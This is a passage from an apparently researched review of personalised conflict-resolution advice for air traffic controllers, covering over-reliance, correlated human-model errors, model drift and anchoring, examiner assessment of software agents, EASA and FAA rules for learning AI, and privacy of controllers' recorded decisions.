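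Westin and colleagues compare experienced controllers' near-total acceptance of advice in their 2015 study with an experiment in which students used a diagnostic aid that was wrong 20 percent of the time. One group of students agreed with the aid in most trials, even when it was wrong. The experimenter suggested that they were trying to learn how reliable it was without their own mistakes affecting the results. Agreeing for that reason is sensible in a laboratory, but not with live traffic.

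### How checking declines

According to the National Research Council, over-reliance can develop because a tool that is nearly always right seldom gives its user a reason to intervene, and people who watch for rare events become less likely to notice them. Better reliability can therefore make the remaining failures harder to catch. The effect is greatest when people have several tasks at once, as controllers in a busy sector do. The Council also lists familiarity as a source of trust and warns that it can lead to pitfalls, but does not measure their size.

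People are also less aware of changes that someone else makes than of changes they make themselves, so they may notice an error late. The Council cites a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed without an alarm. The ship drifted slowly off course, and the crew did not monitor the other sources that would have shown its position.

A controller who discovers a problem late has less room to act. In the crossing example, a 5-degree right turn at the start is enough to keep the aircraft 5 miles apart. If the controller notices the problem three minutes later, the same aircraft has to turn 13 degrees.

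The Council expected that controllers who came to rely on resolution advisories might gradually become worse at resolving conflicts themselves. It called for urgent research because nobody knew how quickly air traffic control skills decline with disuse. The effect may depend on which task the software takes over. The Council suggested that a tool that predicts conflicts might weaken controllers' ability to project flight paths mentally but help them find resolutions. However, *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that automating detection alone makes controllers less aware of the traffic and their resolutions less efficient. Controllers who rarely work out resolutions themselves would also find advisories harder to check, because they would have less to compare them with.

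### What happened when conflict tools failed

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict aid with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulation used Free Flight, a concept that gives pilots more responsibility for choosing routes and keeping their aircraft apart. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

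In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) studied 24 participants and concluded that imperfect resolution advice still helps overall, in both light and heavy traffic, as long as its reliability stays above a threshold. In another 2017 paper, they reported benefits for both novices and professional controllers.

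These results are compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's. Suppose controllers handle 85 percent of conflicts well on their own. Suppose also that, with an aid that is right nine times out of ten, they handle 95 percent well when it is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. Their overall rate rises to 90.5 percent, although they do much worse on the conflicts the aid gets wrong.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*) measured how well people step in after automation fails. They trained 204 students in a simplified air traffic task and gave half of them a tool that resolved conflicts automatically. The other half had a tool that highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the students decided which pairs were in conflict. Both tools missed the same six of the 30 conflicts,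 two in each half-hour scenario, and handled the rest correctly.

Students with the automatic tool took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, enough time for an aircraft at 480 knots to fly 1.6 nautical miles. They did not resolve significantly fewer of these conflicts. An advisory tool falls between these two designs because it proposes an action but leaves the decision to the controller. The experiment suggests that people react later when software does more of the work, but it does not show how long the delay would be with advisories.

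Students were more likely to catch a conflict the automatic tool had missed when their trust had risen above their own average, and less likely when their workload or fatigue had risen. But an earlier study by the same group, with the same tool, found that rising trust made people slower. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that more trust may sometimes mean that people have learned to predict when the tool will fail.

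Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) tested professional controllers with a more deceptive failure in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*. Twenty controllers worked through three eight-minute phases, and the researchers analysed data from 17 of them. The controllers had a set of advanced tools in the first phase, only the tools of a normal workstation in the second, and the advanced tools with faults in the third. In the third phase, the conflict solver marked some aircraft as managed although it had done nothing about their conflict.

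Neither the controllers' ratings of their own performance nor those of expert observers differed significantly between the phases. This is mildly reassuring, but overall ratings do not show how many of the unsolved conflicts the controllers caught, or how soon they caught them. The faulty phase also came straight after eight minutes without the advanced tools, which may have made the controllers more alert than they would be after hours of reliable advice.

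In most of these studies, the tool missed a conflict or failed to act on one. A personal model may also propose a flawed resolution that resembles the controller's own plan, so the controller has to find a mistake in an answer that already seems right.

### Why agreement from a copy is weak evidence

Pairing a controller with a tool can protect against mistakes, because one may not produce the same flawed plan as the other. How well this works depends on how independent their errors are. The National Research Council notes that reliability calculations usually assume independence, although human and machine errors can be linked in ways that are hard to predict.

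A personal model's errors are linked to its user's by design, because it is trained to treat the user's recorded resolutions as correct answers. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that advice matched to a controller will sometimes reproduce human errors.

As an illustration, suppose a controller's first plan is flawed in 4 of every 100 conflicts. A tool with the same error rate but independent errors would also be flawed in 4 percent of those 4 cases, or 0.16 of every 100 conflicts. A personal tool that reproduces 80 percent of the controller's flawed plans would share the flaw in 3.2 of every 100, which is twenty times as many. If both tools are flawed equally often, 10,000 conflicts divide up as follows:

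| | Independent tool | Personal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and advisory both flawed | 16 | 320 |
| Only the controller's plan flawed | 384 | 80 |
| Only the advisory flawed | 384 | 80 |
| Both sound | 9,216 | 9,520 |

This calculation assumes for now that the plan and the advisory agree whenever both are sound or both are flawed. Before seeing any advice, the controller has a 4 percent chance of being wrong. Agreement from the independent tool reduces this to 0.17 percent (16 out of 9,232). Agreement from the personal tool reduces it only to 3.3 percent (320 out of 9,840), so the controller learns very little from it, even though both tools are equally accurate.

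Independence helps only if the controller usually settles disagreements correctly. Suppose the controller goes ahead whenever the plan and the advisory agree, and chooses the sound option in 90 percent of the cases where only one is flawed. About 93 flawed instructions in 10,000 would then reach pilots with the independent tool, compared with 336 with the personal one. If the controller chose at random in those cases, 400 would reach pilots with either tool, the same as with no tool.

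The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and the true share probably depends on the kind of mistake. A personal model is unlikely to reproduce a slip, such as misreading a level once, but it may well reproduce a habit. If it repeated only 20 percent of the flawed plans, the controller and the model would share a flaw in 0.8 of every 100 conflicts, which is still five times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

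A separate check for loss of separation would catch many of the flaws that a controller and their model share, but it could miss some. For example, if a controller got used to small turns in a simulator where aircraft respond instantly, the model might recommend the same turns, and a check that doesn't account for pilot delay would pass them.

Group and optimised models are not fully independent of the controller either. A group model can repeat mistakes that its controllers learned in the same training, and an optimised model may use the same faulty wind forecast as the controller. Both would still be less likely than an individual model to repeat mistakes peculiar to that controller.

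### What familiar advice saves

Supporters of personal advice can reply that unfamiliar advice takes more of the controller's attention. The calculation above assumes that sound resolutions always agree, but an independent tool would often propose a different safe one. If the tool and the controller chose the same resolution only half the time when both were sound, they would differ in 5,376 of the 10,000 conflicts. Only one in seven of those differences would involve a flaw, and the controller might start to dismiss them all.

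An ideal personal tool would differ from its user in only 160 conflicts, and in each of these one of the two plans would be flawed. Disagreement would therefore be a clear warning, but it would reveal only 80 of the controller's 400 flawed plans. With a real model, the warning would be less clear, because the model would also differ from its user whenever it mispredicted what the user would do.

In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied losses of separation in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 that happened even though the conflict detection tool worked as designed. They suggest that controllers who spend time examining the tool's alerts may have less time to look for conflicts themselves. Advice that takes less time to judge could ease that problem.

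The direct evidence on speed comes from Shannon, where controllers answered advisories based on their own solutions one second faster than those based on a colleague's. At 20 advisories an hour, that would save only 20 seconds, although a controller who accepts an advisory also saves the time needed to work out an alternative. The experiment did not measure whether controllers used the saved time to look at other traffic. They may have answered faster because they recognised a good resolution, or because they checked it less.

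The evidence for over-reliance on personalised advice is just as indirect. The failure studies show that people can depend too much on automation, but none compared familiar with unfamiliar advice. The Shannon controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions, so they did not approve everything that resembled their own work. But those solutions were all safe, so the rejections do not show that the controllers would have caught a flawed one.

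None of the three trials of personalised advice deliberately included wrong advisories, and participants in the Shannon and 2015 trials were told beforehand that the advice would always solve the conflict. These were reasonable choices for studying preference, but they gave controllers little reason to check whether an advisory was safe.

### An experiment with flawed advice

To measure the effect, researchers could record each controller's resolutions and then prepare sound and flawed advisories in both the controller's style and a colleague's. The flaws would have to be equally hard to see in both styles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes realistic flaws, such as a resolution that solves one conflict but creates another, or one that ignores information only the controller has. In a separate set of conflicts, the advisories could repeat the controller's own recorded mistakes, which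 a personal model would reproduce.

The controllers would know how reliable the advice was, but not which advisories were flawed. They would also do their other usual tasks, because people monitor automation less well when they have several things to do. The researchers could record acceptance, trust ratings, eye movements and how long each controller took to notice a flaw. The 2015 simulator turned aircraft amber 60 seconds before a loss of separation, so researchers could count the errors controllers caught before that warning.

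The invented results below show why both kinds of advice are necessary:

| Advisory | Accepted in the controller's own style | Accepted in a colleague's style |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 75% |
| Flawed | 60% | 40% |
| Difference | 30 points | 35 points |

A trial with only sound advice would show a 15 percentage point gain in acceptance when the advice matched the controller's own style. But acceptance of flawed advice rose by 20 points (second row), so the controllers also became slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

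The researchers would need about 97 responses to flawed advice in each style to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 60 percent. If 5 percent of the advisories were flawed, that would take about 3,900 advisories. With 34 controllers, as in the MAHALO trial, each would receive about 114, or nearly five hours' work at one every two and a half minutes. The experiment would actually need somewhat more advisories, because responses from the same controller are related. Making flaws more common would shorten the experiment, but controllers would probably become more vigilant than they would be with a reliable tool.

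In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), researchers similarly recommend that organisations evaluate people and algorithms together, using good, mediocre and poor advice.

### Plans first, second options and practice

One remedy is to ask for the controller's plan before showing the advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of support for pilots, links inappropriate reliance to tools that deliver a complete recommendation without supporting the rest of the decision. A controller could select an aircraft and drag a line to the intended heading before the tool responds. This would keep the controller practising and prevent the advisory from suggesting the answer first.

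If a controller draws a flawed plan and their personal model produces the same one, the flaw still goes through. An independent model would be a better check on the plan, although the extra step takes time. If it took ten seconds, an aircraft at 480 knots would fly 1.3 nautical miles in that time, so the step suits early planning better than urgent conflicts.

A second option from an independent model could expose some of the remaining errors. In the illustration, the controller and the personal tool share a flaw in 320 of 10,000 conflicts. If the second option is also flawed in 4 percent of those, neither option would be sound in about 13 conflicts. The controller would still have to recognise the better option, and the trials of personalised advice did not test a display with two options. The CORA trials showed that comparing options also takes time, so a developer might show a second one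 only when it differs in an important way, such as by leaving more room for a late turn.

Explaining advice in more detail is not a reliable substitute for offering a second option. Westin and colleagues cite research showing that well-designed explanations can increase trust and acceptance while hiding the automation's errors.

Some experimental evidence supports practice without the tool. The National Research Council describes a flight-simulator study in which people took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they were about 66 percent better at detecting engine faults than before, and the improvement lasted about 20 minutes. If the same held for conflict advice, a controller would have to work without it for about a third of the time to keep the full benefit.

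Detecting engine faults is simpler than resolving conflicts, but the Council also describes a study by Hilburn that used experienced controllers and simulated Amsterdam traffic. Switching between manual control and resolution advice as traffic changed reduced workload compared with keeping either one throughout, especially in heavy traffic. Monitoring also tended to be better. The Council warns that very frequent switching can harm performance. Both studies concern alertness during a session, so they do not show how much practice controllers need to keep their skills over several years.

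### Giving some flights wholly to automation

De Rooij and colleagues propose dividing the work by flight. Software would handle routine flights from entry to exit, and controllers would handle the rest. This is meant to keep controllers practising on the flights that need the most skill, instead of approving advice for every flight. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre is developing a shared airspace of this kind.

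De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, tested flight-allocation methods with Maastricht controllers. They preferred a method based on how much each flight interacts with others to a simpler one based on traffic flows. The interaction-based method was also slightly more efficient. The controllers largely agreed on which flights were the simplest and most complex, so de Rooij suggests that the method may not need to be adjusted for each person.

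Dividing flights between the software and the controller creates a problem when a flight managed by one conflicts with a flight managed by the other. If the software moves only its own aircraft, it saves the controller work, but its solution may be inefficient. If the controller has to solve the conflict, they need to know what both aircraft are doing. In an earlier experiment by de Rooij and colleagues, six controllers seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated, although controllers would remain responsible for every flight in the proposed system.

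Some developers prefer a narrower role for automation. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, limit their digital assistant to supporting functions. They held workshops with expert controllers to work out which tasks it could acceptably take over and when.

Allocating flights between controllers and automation avoids over-reliance on personal advice only for flights that controllers handle without such advice. If a personal model advised on the complex flights, the controller could again approve familiar mistakes, now in the most demanding traffic. Handling only complex flights might also weaken the routine skills a controller would need if the automation failed and returned all the traffic at once. Researchers could check this by testing the same controllers on routine and complex traffic without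 automation, before they begin sharing the airspace with it and again after several months.

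## Drift away from expert practice, and how it can be checked

Drift is a gradual movement of the advisory tool, the controller or both away from the expert norm, which is the range of resolutions that qualified controllers and their examiners judge to be safe, sound practice. A controller who checks every advisory can still end up following poor advice if the standard they check against is changing. Each step is small, so the advice looks much the same from one day to the next, and a program that checks only for loss of separation does not flag the drift until the margin has almost gone.

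### Copying, ageing and feedback

Three processes can take a personal tool outside the norm, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Process | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model reproduces one controller's poor habits | Models have reproduced individual habits in tests, but the trials did not show one passing on a harmful habit |
| Ageing | Procedures, traffic or the controller change, and the model does not | Observed in simulation after a change of traffic; inferred for changes in procedures or in the controller |
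| Feedback | The model retrains on responses to its own advice and reinforces itself | Inferred; the trials of personalised advice did not retrain their models |

In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues warn that models built to match controllers may also reproduce inefficiencies, such as turning aircraft too far or leaving more room than necessary. Guleria's personal models, for example, closely reproduced the unusually large turns of the two controllers who knew the Singapore airspace. If local knowledge did not justify those turns, the models would have passed on an inefficient habit. A gap created by copying exists from the first day, so it counts as drift only if it grows.

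In Kloosterman's simulations, the networks predicted headings much less accurately on a reversed route, which shows that a model can become outdated when traffic changes. A new procedure could have a similar effect. It is less clear how quickly controllers' own habits change, because the studies recorded each person only over days or weeks.

Pham and colleagues criticise existing models for not accounting for changes in controllers' behaviour. They propose updating a model from recorded data whenever its decisions differ from the controller's. Their broader aim is "co-evolution", in which the software adapts to the controller's choices while the controller learns from the software's predictions. Continuous updating would keep a model current, but it could also create a feedback loop, because much of the new data would consist of the controller's responses to the model's own advice.

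### How small changes accumulate

Suppose the expert norm for the distance between two crossing aircraft is 7 nautical miles, although a real norm would be a range. The tool starts by proposing turns that leave 7 miles. In each cycle, the controller trims 0.1 miles from the proposed distance, perhaps to shorten the detour, and the tool adopts the result. If a is the advised margin, the update is

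new a = a − 0.1

After ten cycles the margin is 6 miles. After 20 it is 5, the legal minimum, where a separation check would finally stop it.

A developer can slow this by anchoring the advice, which means giving the norm some weight, w, in every update:

new a = (1 − w) × (a − 0.1) + w × 7

The advice settles where the update no longer changes it, at 7 − 0.1 × (1 − w) / w. With a weight of 0.2, that is 6.6 miles:

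| Cycles | Advice without an anchor | Advice with a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 miles | 7.0 miles |
| 5 | 6.5 miles | 6.7 miles |
| 10 | 6.0 miles | 6.6 miles |
| 20 | 5.0 miles | 6.6 miles |

A weight of 0.1 would let the advice fall to 6.1 miles, while a weight of 0.5 would hold it at 6.9.

Whether the margin keeps falling depends on why the controller trims it. A controller with a settled preference for 6.8 miles would stop after two cycles, and the tool would have learned that preference. The margin keeps falling only if the controller judges each proposal against the last one, so that 6.9 miles starts to look normal and 6.8 seems a small step. The MAHALO results fit settled preferences better, because controllers generally responded better to optimised advice that was close to the margin they had used weeks earlier. But the trial did not retrain its models, so it could not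 show whether preferences move over many cycles.

Feedback can also occur without trimming. In the earlier example of a tool that started from the group's habits, one controller had turned right in five of six cases, and the tool estimated a 69 percent chance of a right turn. Suppose the tool now proposes a right turn in each of the next 60 conflicts. Without advice, the controller would have turned right in 42 of them and left in 18. The controller accepts the proposed right turn in ten of those 18, about the rate at which the Shannon controllers accepted a colleague's solution. The tool therefore records 52 right turns, and its estimate rises to (11 + 52) / (16 + 60), or 83 percent. Without the advice, the estimate would have been 70 percent, so the tool now greatly overstates a preference that has not changed.

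A developer could avoid this by updating the model only from conflicts that the controller resolved without advice. If one conflict in five came without advice, the tool would need five times as much traffic to learn the same amount. The controller would also get some of the manual practice that helps guard against over-reliance.

### What anchoring costs

An anchor also pulls the advice away from controllers who have good reasons to differ. Suppose a controller always wants 10 miles and corrects every proposal to that distance. With a weight of 0.2, the advice settles at 9.4 miles (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7), and the controller has to keep correcting it. In the crossing example, the proposed turn would be only about one degree too small, and rounding the heading to the nearest 5 degrees would usually remove the difference. With a weight of 0.5, the advice would settle at 8.5 miles and the turn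 would be about 3 degrees too small.

The drawback of anchoring grows with the controller's distance from the norm, so anchoring serves unusual controllers worst, although they gain most from a personal model. Anchoring also works only for quantities, because a tool cannot average passing one aircraft behind another with passing it in front. If examiners consider both sound, there is no reason for the tool to pull the controller towards either.

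Alternatively, the tool could have a permitted range, following the controller freely between 6 and 10 miles but no further. It would fit anyone inside the range just as closely, but in the trimming example the advice would drift to 6 miles and stay there. Anchoring suits a norm with a clear best value, but examiners usually mean something closer to a range when they refer to sound practice.

### Who decides what counts as expert practice

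Part of the norm is written down. Regulations set the separation minimums, and neighbouring sectors agree on the levels at which aircraft cross between them. UK law also sets requirements for controller training, and NATS turns these into course objectives. Carvell and colleagues list 39 objectives that instructors can assess in practical exercises. Some are easy to verify, such as whether aircraft leave the sector as agreed, but others call for judgement, such as whether a trainee "selects the most appropriate separation method".

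Westin and colleagues argue that air traffic management can lack a "gold standard" for the best solution, since the shortest path is not always the best, and that the human can then be the best judge. This leaves open which human should judge. A controller cannot be the only judge of their own drift, and de Jong and Borst noted that an individual examiner may favour their own way of working.

Carvell and colleagues measured how closely examiners agree. At least seven college instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by software. The rank correlation between two instructors' scores averaged 0.59. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.64. Both figures were far above those from randomly shuffled scores, and the instructors scored software as consistently as people.

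The researchers describe this as strong agreement, but at 0.59 two instructors can still grade the same run quite differently. If we treat 0.59 as the reliability of one instructor's score, the Spearman–Brown formula for pooled ratings gives a reliability of 0.81 for the average of three instructors and 0.91 for seven. A panel is therefore a much better source for the norm than a single examiner.

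The panel's voting rule would determine how wide the norm is. If each of seven examiners independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting a resolution, all seven would accept it only 21 percent of the time, but a majority would do so 97 percent of the time. A strict rule makes sense for safety, because one examiner may have seen a danger that the others missed. For style, a resolution that a sizeable minority considers sound should stay inside the norm. Disagreement about style is useful to developers because it shows where personal preferences can vary without harm.

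Examiners who trained at the same college may also agree on a local habit. Controllers in Lisbon and Malmö had different local habits in the CORA trials, so a panel from either centre might have rejected the other's normal practice. Including outside examiners would help. The panel would also have to revisit its decisions as procedures improve.

### Handing a sector to someone with another style

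Westin and colleagues give shift handovers as an argument against personalised automation. At the end of a shift, a controller hands the sector to a colleague, along with any resolutions still in progress. The incoming controller has to understand what the outgoing controller is doing and why, which is easier when everyone follows common procedures.

Suppose the outgoing controller likes to leave 10 miles between aircraft and has accepted a 16-degree right turn in the crossing example. The incoming controller prefers 6 miles and would have chosen a 7-degree turn. If the tool switches to the new controller's model immediately, it may propose turning the aircraft partway back. This would save a little distance but require another radio instruction to the pilot for a conflict that was already solved. The tool could instead keep existing resolutions and use the new model only for new conflicts.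 It could also show the intention behind each existing turn, such as "pass behind, 10 miles".

A controller's personal preference for returning aircraft to their routes late can also create work for the controller of the next sector. One of NATS's training objectives is to position aircraft suitably for the receiving controller.

Controllers already hand over traffic to colleagues with different styles, but a personal tool might still make handovers harder by preserving differences that shared advice would have reduced. The trials of personalised advice did not test handovers between controllers with different models. Researchers could do this by counting the questions and corrective instructions in the first five minutes after a handover, and comparing handovers where the two controllers use their own models with handovers where both use the same group model.

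### Starting with familiar advice, then changing it

In their 2015 study, Westin and colleagues suggested that a tool could match its user closely only when first introduced. As the controller came to trust and use it, the tool would gradually reduce the match and propose better solutions than the controller's old ones, serving as a trainer as well as an adviser. The researchers presented this as a hypothetical use of the link between matching and acceptance.

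The proposal amounts to raising the norm's weight in the anchoring formula over time. For a controller who prefers 10 miles, with a norm of 7, the exact turn in the crossing example would shrink from about 15 degrees to 9 as the weight rose from 0 to 1. If the tool rounds headings to the nearest 5 degrees, the controller would see 15 degrees for months and then 10, so a gradual change in the model could appear sudden.

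The proposal has a sound motive, because a tool that always matches its user cannot correct poor habits, and matching probably helps most when a tool is new. Controllers may also accept less than a full match. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Guleria and colleagues in which controllers generally preferred matching advice but were also inclined towards balanced solutions that made manoeuvres more efficient. However, that finding concerns different kinds of advice and doesn't show how controllers would respond to advice that changes over time.

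However, a controller who trusts a tool because it agrees with them has learned little about the quality of its other advice. If the tool then changes, the controller may keep accepting its proposals out of habit, including any that are wrong. Controllers may also reject the new advice, just as the Shannon controllers rejected colleagues' solutions more often than their own. A tool that retrains on their responses would then move back towards the old habits, so examiners would have to set the target for teaching.

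A tool can teach only where one solution is clearly better. Westin and colleagues say they do not expect every conflict to have such a solution. If two margins are equally sound, moving a controller from one to the other adds work for no benefit.

Secrecy would make these problems worse, because controllers who do not know that the advice is meant to change cannot tell whether a change is intended to teach them or is a fault. The MAHALO guidelines by Cocchioni and colleagues partly address this by calling for an explanation whenever a tool goes against its user's preferences. A centre could also teach controllers in a simulator, where they can compare their solutions with a panel's without risk to traffic. To find out whether a tool had taught anything, researchers would need to remove the advice after several months and measure the margins controllers keep without it.

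### Limits and tests before each update

The simplest protection is to restrict what a personal model can change. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend personalising only where a safety risk assessment allows it, and only those aspects in which the controller is consistent. One possible division is:

| Part of the advice | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Minimum separation | The regulator, for everyone |
| Exit level and point | The neighbouring sectors, by agreement |
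| Allowance for late pilot responses | Examiners, for everyone |
| Margin above the minimum | The controller, within the examiners' range |
| Passing behind or in front | The controller, where both are sound |
| Amount of detail on the display | The controller |

Pham and colleagues suggest personalising further, by analysing each controller's tolerance of risk and letting controllers choose how much the software does on its own, including carrying out some resolutions under specific conditions. Getting a display preference wrong does little harm, but a tool that adapts to a controller's tolerance of risk removes a safeguard where that controller most needs one.

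A developer should also run every new version through a fixed set of scenarios before it replaces the old one. The results must be compared with those of the version that examiners first approved, as well as those of the previous version. Suppose average margins may not change by more than half a mile. In the trimming example, each version differs from the last by only 0.1 miles, so it would always pass a comparison with its predecessor. The version from the sixth cycle would fail a comparison with the original.

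If a model passes 300 varied scenarios without a loss of separation, a developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in no more than about 1 percent of such conflicts. An agent as fast as the one from Tran and colleagues would complete the test in about nine seconds. Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend measuring personalised systems against performance indicators, because copying an individual could make the overall system less efficient. Suitable measures include extra distance flown and the number of instructions. A fixed set of scenarios does not reveal when a model has become outdated, because old scenarios may still count the old answer as correct after a procedure changes. The developer therefore has to add new scenarios and retire outdated ones.

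Each controller's model can also be compared with a group model. If it starts leaving much less room than the group model in the same scenarios, someone should investigate. This comparison fails if all the controllers drift together. For example, if everyone in a centre cut the room they left by 0.1 miles each cycle, and the group model was retrained on their responses, the gap between the personal and group models would stay at zero. The developer would therefore need to keep a group model from before the tool was introduced, and update it only with recordings made without advice.

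Mallard's readable strategy library would make some of these checks easier, because an examiner could see which entry had changed.

### Putting software through a controllers' exam

Automatic tests measure distances and count errors, but examiners can recognise poor technique that has not yet caused an error. Carvell and colleagues, working on Project Bluebird, developed a way for examiners to assess software by adapting NATS's five-month basic course for trainee en-route controllers. Over a year, they held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which objectives to include. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and left out communication and human factors.

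Software agents can practise on about 30 training exercises. The examination consists of three half-hour simulations, which the developers keep out of the practice set, as the college does with trainees. An instructor watches each run, grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error seldom leads to failure, but repeated errors may. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

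The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient flight plans. The developers revised Hawk after the first round, and the examiners tested it again:

| Agent and date | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
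| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling in the first round because instructors recognised its techniques. Falcon tended to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones. The developers used the written reports to decide what to fix. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels. The developers gave those levels higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its level. The developers also changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier, which improved its planning.

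Neither agent passed on safety. The assessor recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk, although the aircraft always stayed far enough apart. Hawk would have had a perfect score on a test that counted only losses of separation. This is the strongest evidence that examiners can catch problems that automatic checks miss. Such a test could also miss drift towards narrow margins, because a drifting model may go a long time without losing separation.

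The study was not about drift, and neither agent was a model of an individual controller. The exam covers only the first stage of training, so passing it would not show that a tool was fit for live traffic. Hawk's improvement may be partly specific to the exam, because both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises and the developers had read the reports on the first round.

A centre could adapt the method by mixing replays of a model's original and updated versions and asking instructors to grade them without knowing which was which. It could do the same with recordings of the controller working without advice, which would show whether the person had drifted as well. Three half-hour runs for each of 34 controllers, the number in the MAHALO trial, would take 51 hours of observation. Examiners could do that once a year, but not for every update, so automatic tests would be needed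 in between.

### Regulators and tools that keep learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still preparing rules on AI in aviation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. By September 2026, the comment period had closed but EASA had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

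EASA is basing this work on a 2024 concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which is not binding. An advisory that a controller is free to reject would probably count as Level 1, assistance to humans. What EASA will accept at first depends on how the software learned and how critical it is:

- Supervised models, such as Guleria's, may not be used in software at the two highest assurance levels for air traffic management.
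- Models from unsupervised learning, which includes the clustering that Regtuit and colleagues used, may be used only at the lowest of the four levels.
- Reinforcement learning was left for a later edition. EASA (2026) added it in a draft that was open for comment until August.

The 2024 limits reflect a lack of experience, and EASA plans to revisit them.

A tool that keeps learning in use would probably face a further obstacle. In a summary of its approach for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) expects evidence of control over a system's configuration, and asks how data drift (a change in the data a model receives) and declining performance will be detected after deployment. It does not expressly rule out continuous learning, but a model that retrained itself overnight would no longer be the version the developer had supplied evidence for.

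Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also quotes the EU's AI Act, which calls for checks on bias in high-risk systems "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A personal model's outputs influence its inputs in this way when it retrains on responses to its own advice.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays as its designer left it, from "learning" AI, which adapts in use. The FAA wants a separate safety assurance method for each. Frequently updating a fixed version falls between the two, but the need to assure each update limits how often a developer can make one, according to the roadmap as quoted by the trade site Unmanned Airspace. The roadmap covers aircraft and their systems in flight, so it indicates how the FAA thinks about learning software but sets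 no rules for controllers' tools.

According to EASA's summary, a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The summary has no separate category for tools that differ from user to user, but by that reasoning, evidence for one controller's model would not automatically cover a colleague's. A centre with 34 controllers might therefore need 34 sets of evidence.

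This favours a shared program with a few personal settings. If controllers could choose a margin from 6 to 10 miles in half-mile steps, and whether to pass behind or in front, they would have 18 combinations. A developer could test all of them on 300 scenarios in 5,400 runs and seek approval for the whole range. Controllers could then change their settings without creating an untested version.

### Who may use a controller's recordings

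A personal model is also a detailed record of how someone works. If a test shows that the model leaves narrow margins, the controller may do the same, so testing the model can also mean assessing the controller. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, note that operators may fear that constant monitoring will be used to evaluate and remove them. They recommend introducing such systems gradually and openly. Their paper is about sensors that track fatigue and workload, but the concern applies equally to recorded decisions. Pham and colleagues would combine both kinds of data by adding eye tracking and voice-stress analysis to the controller's recorded actions.

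The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people, which includes a named controller's recordings and probably a model tied to that controller. An employer needs a lawful basis and a stated purpose for using them, and controllers can ask for a copy of their data. Waller lists personal data privacy and the risk of de-skilling among the subjects of EASA's ethics assessment. Neither the regulation nor the assessment settles whether an employer may use a model built for advice to judge a controller's competence. That would depend on the stated purpose, national employment law and agreements with staff.

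A centre could separate these uses before it starts recording. Developers and examiners could see models under code numbers, and only the controller would see the comparison with colleagues. The centre should define an exception in advance for serious safety findings, because an examiner who discovers that a controller regularly leaves too little room between aircraft cannot reasonably keep it confidential. If controllers expect any unusual choice to count against them, they may work more cautiously in the simulator than on shift, and the model will learn that cautious style instead of their usual one.
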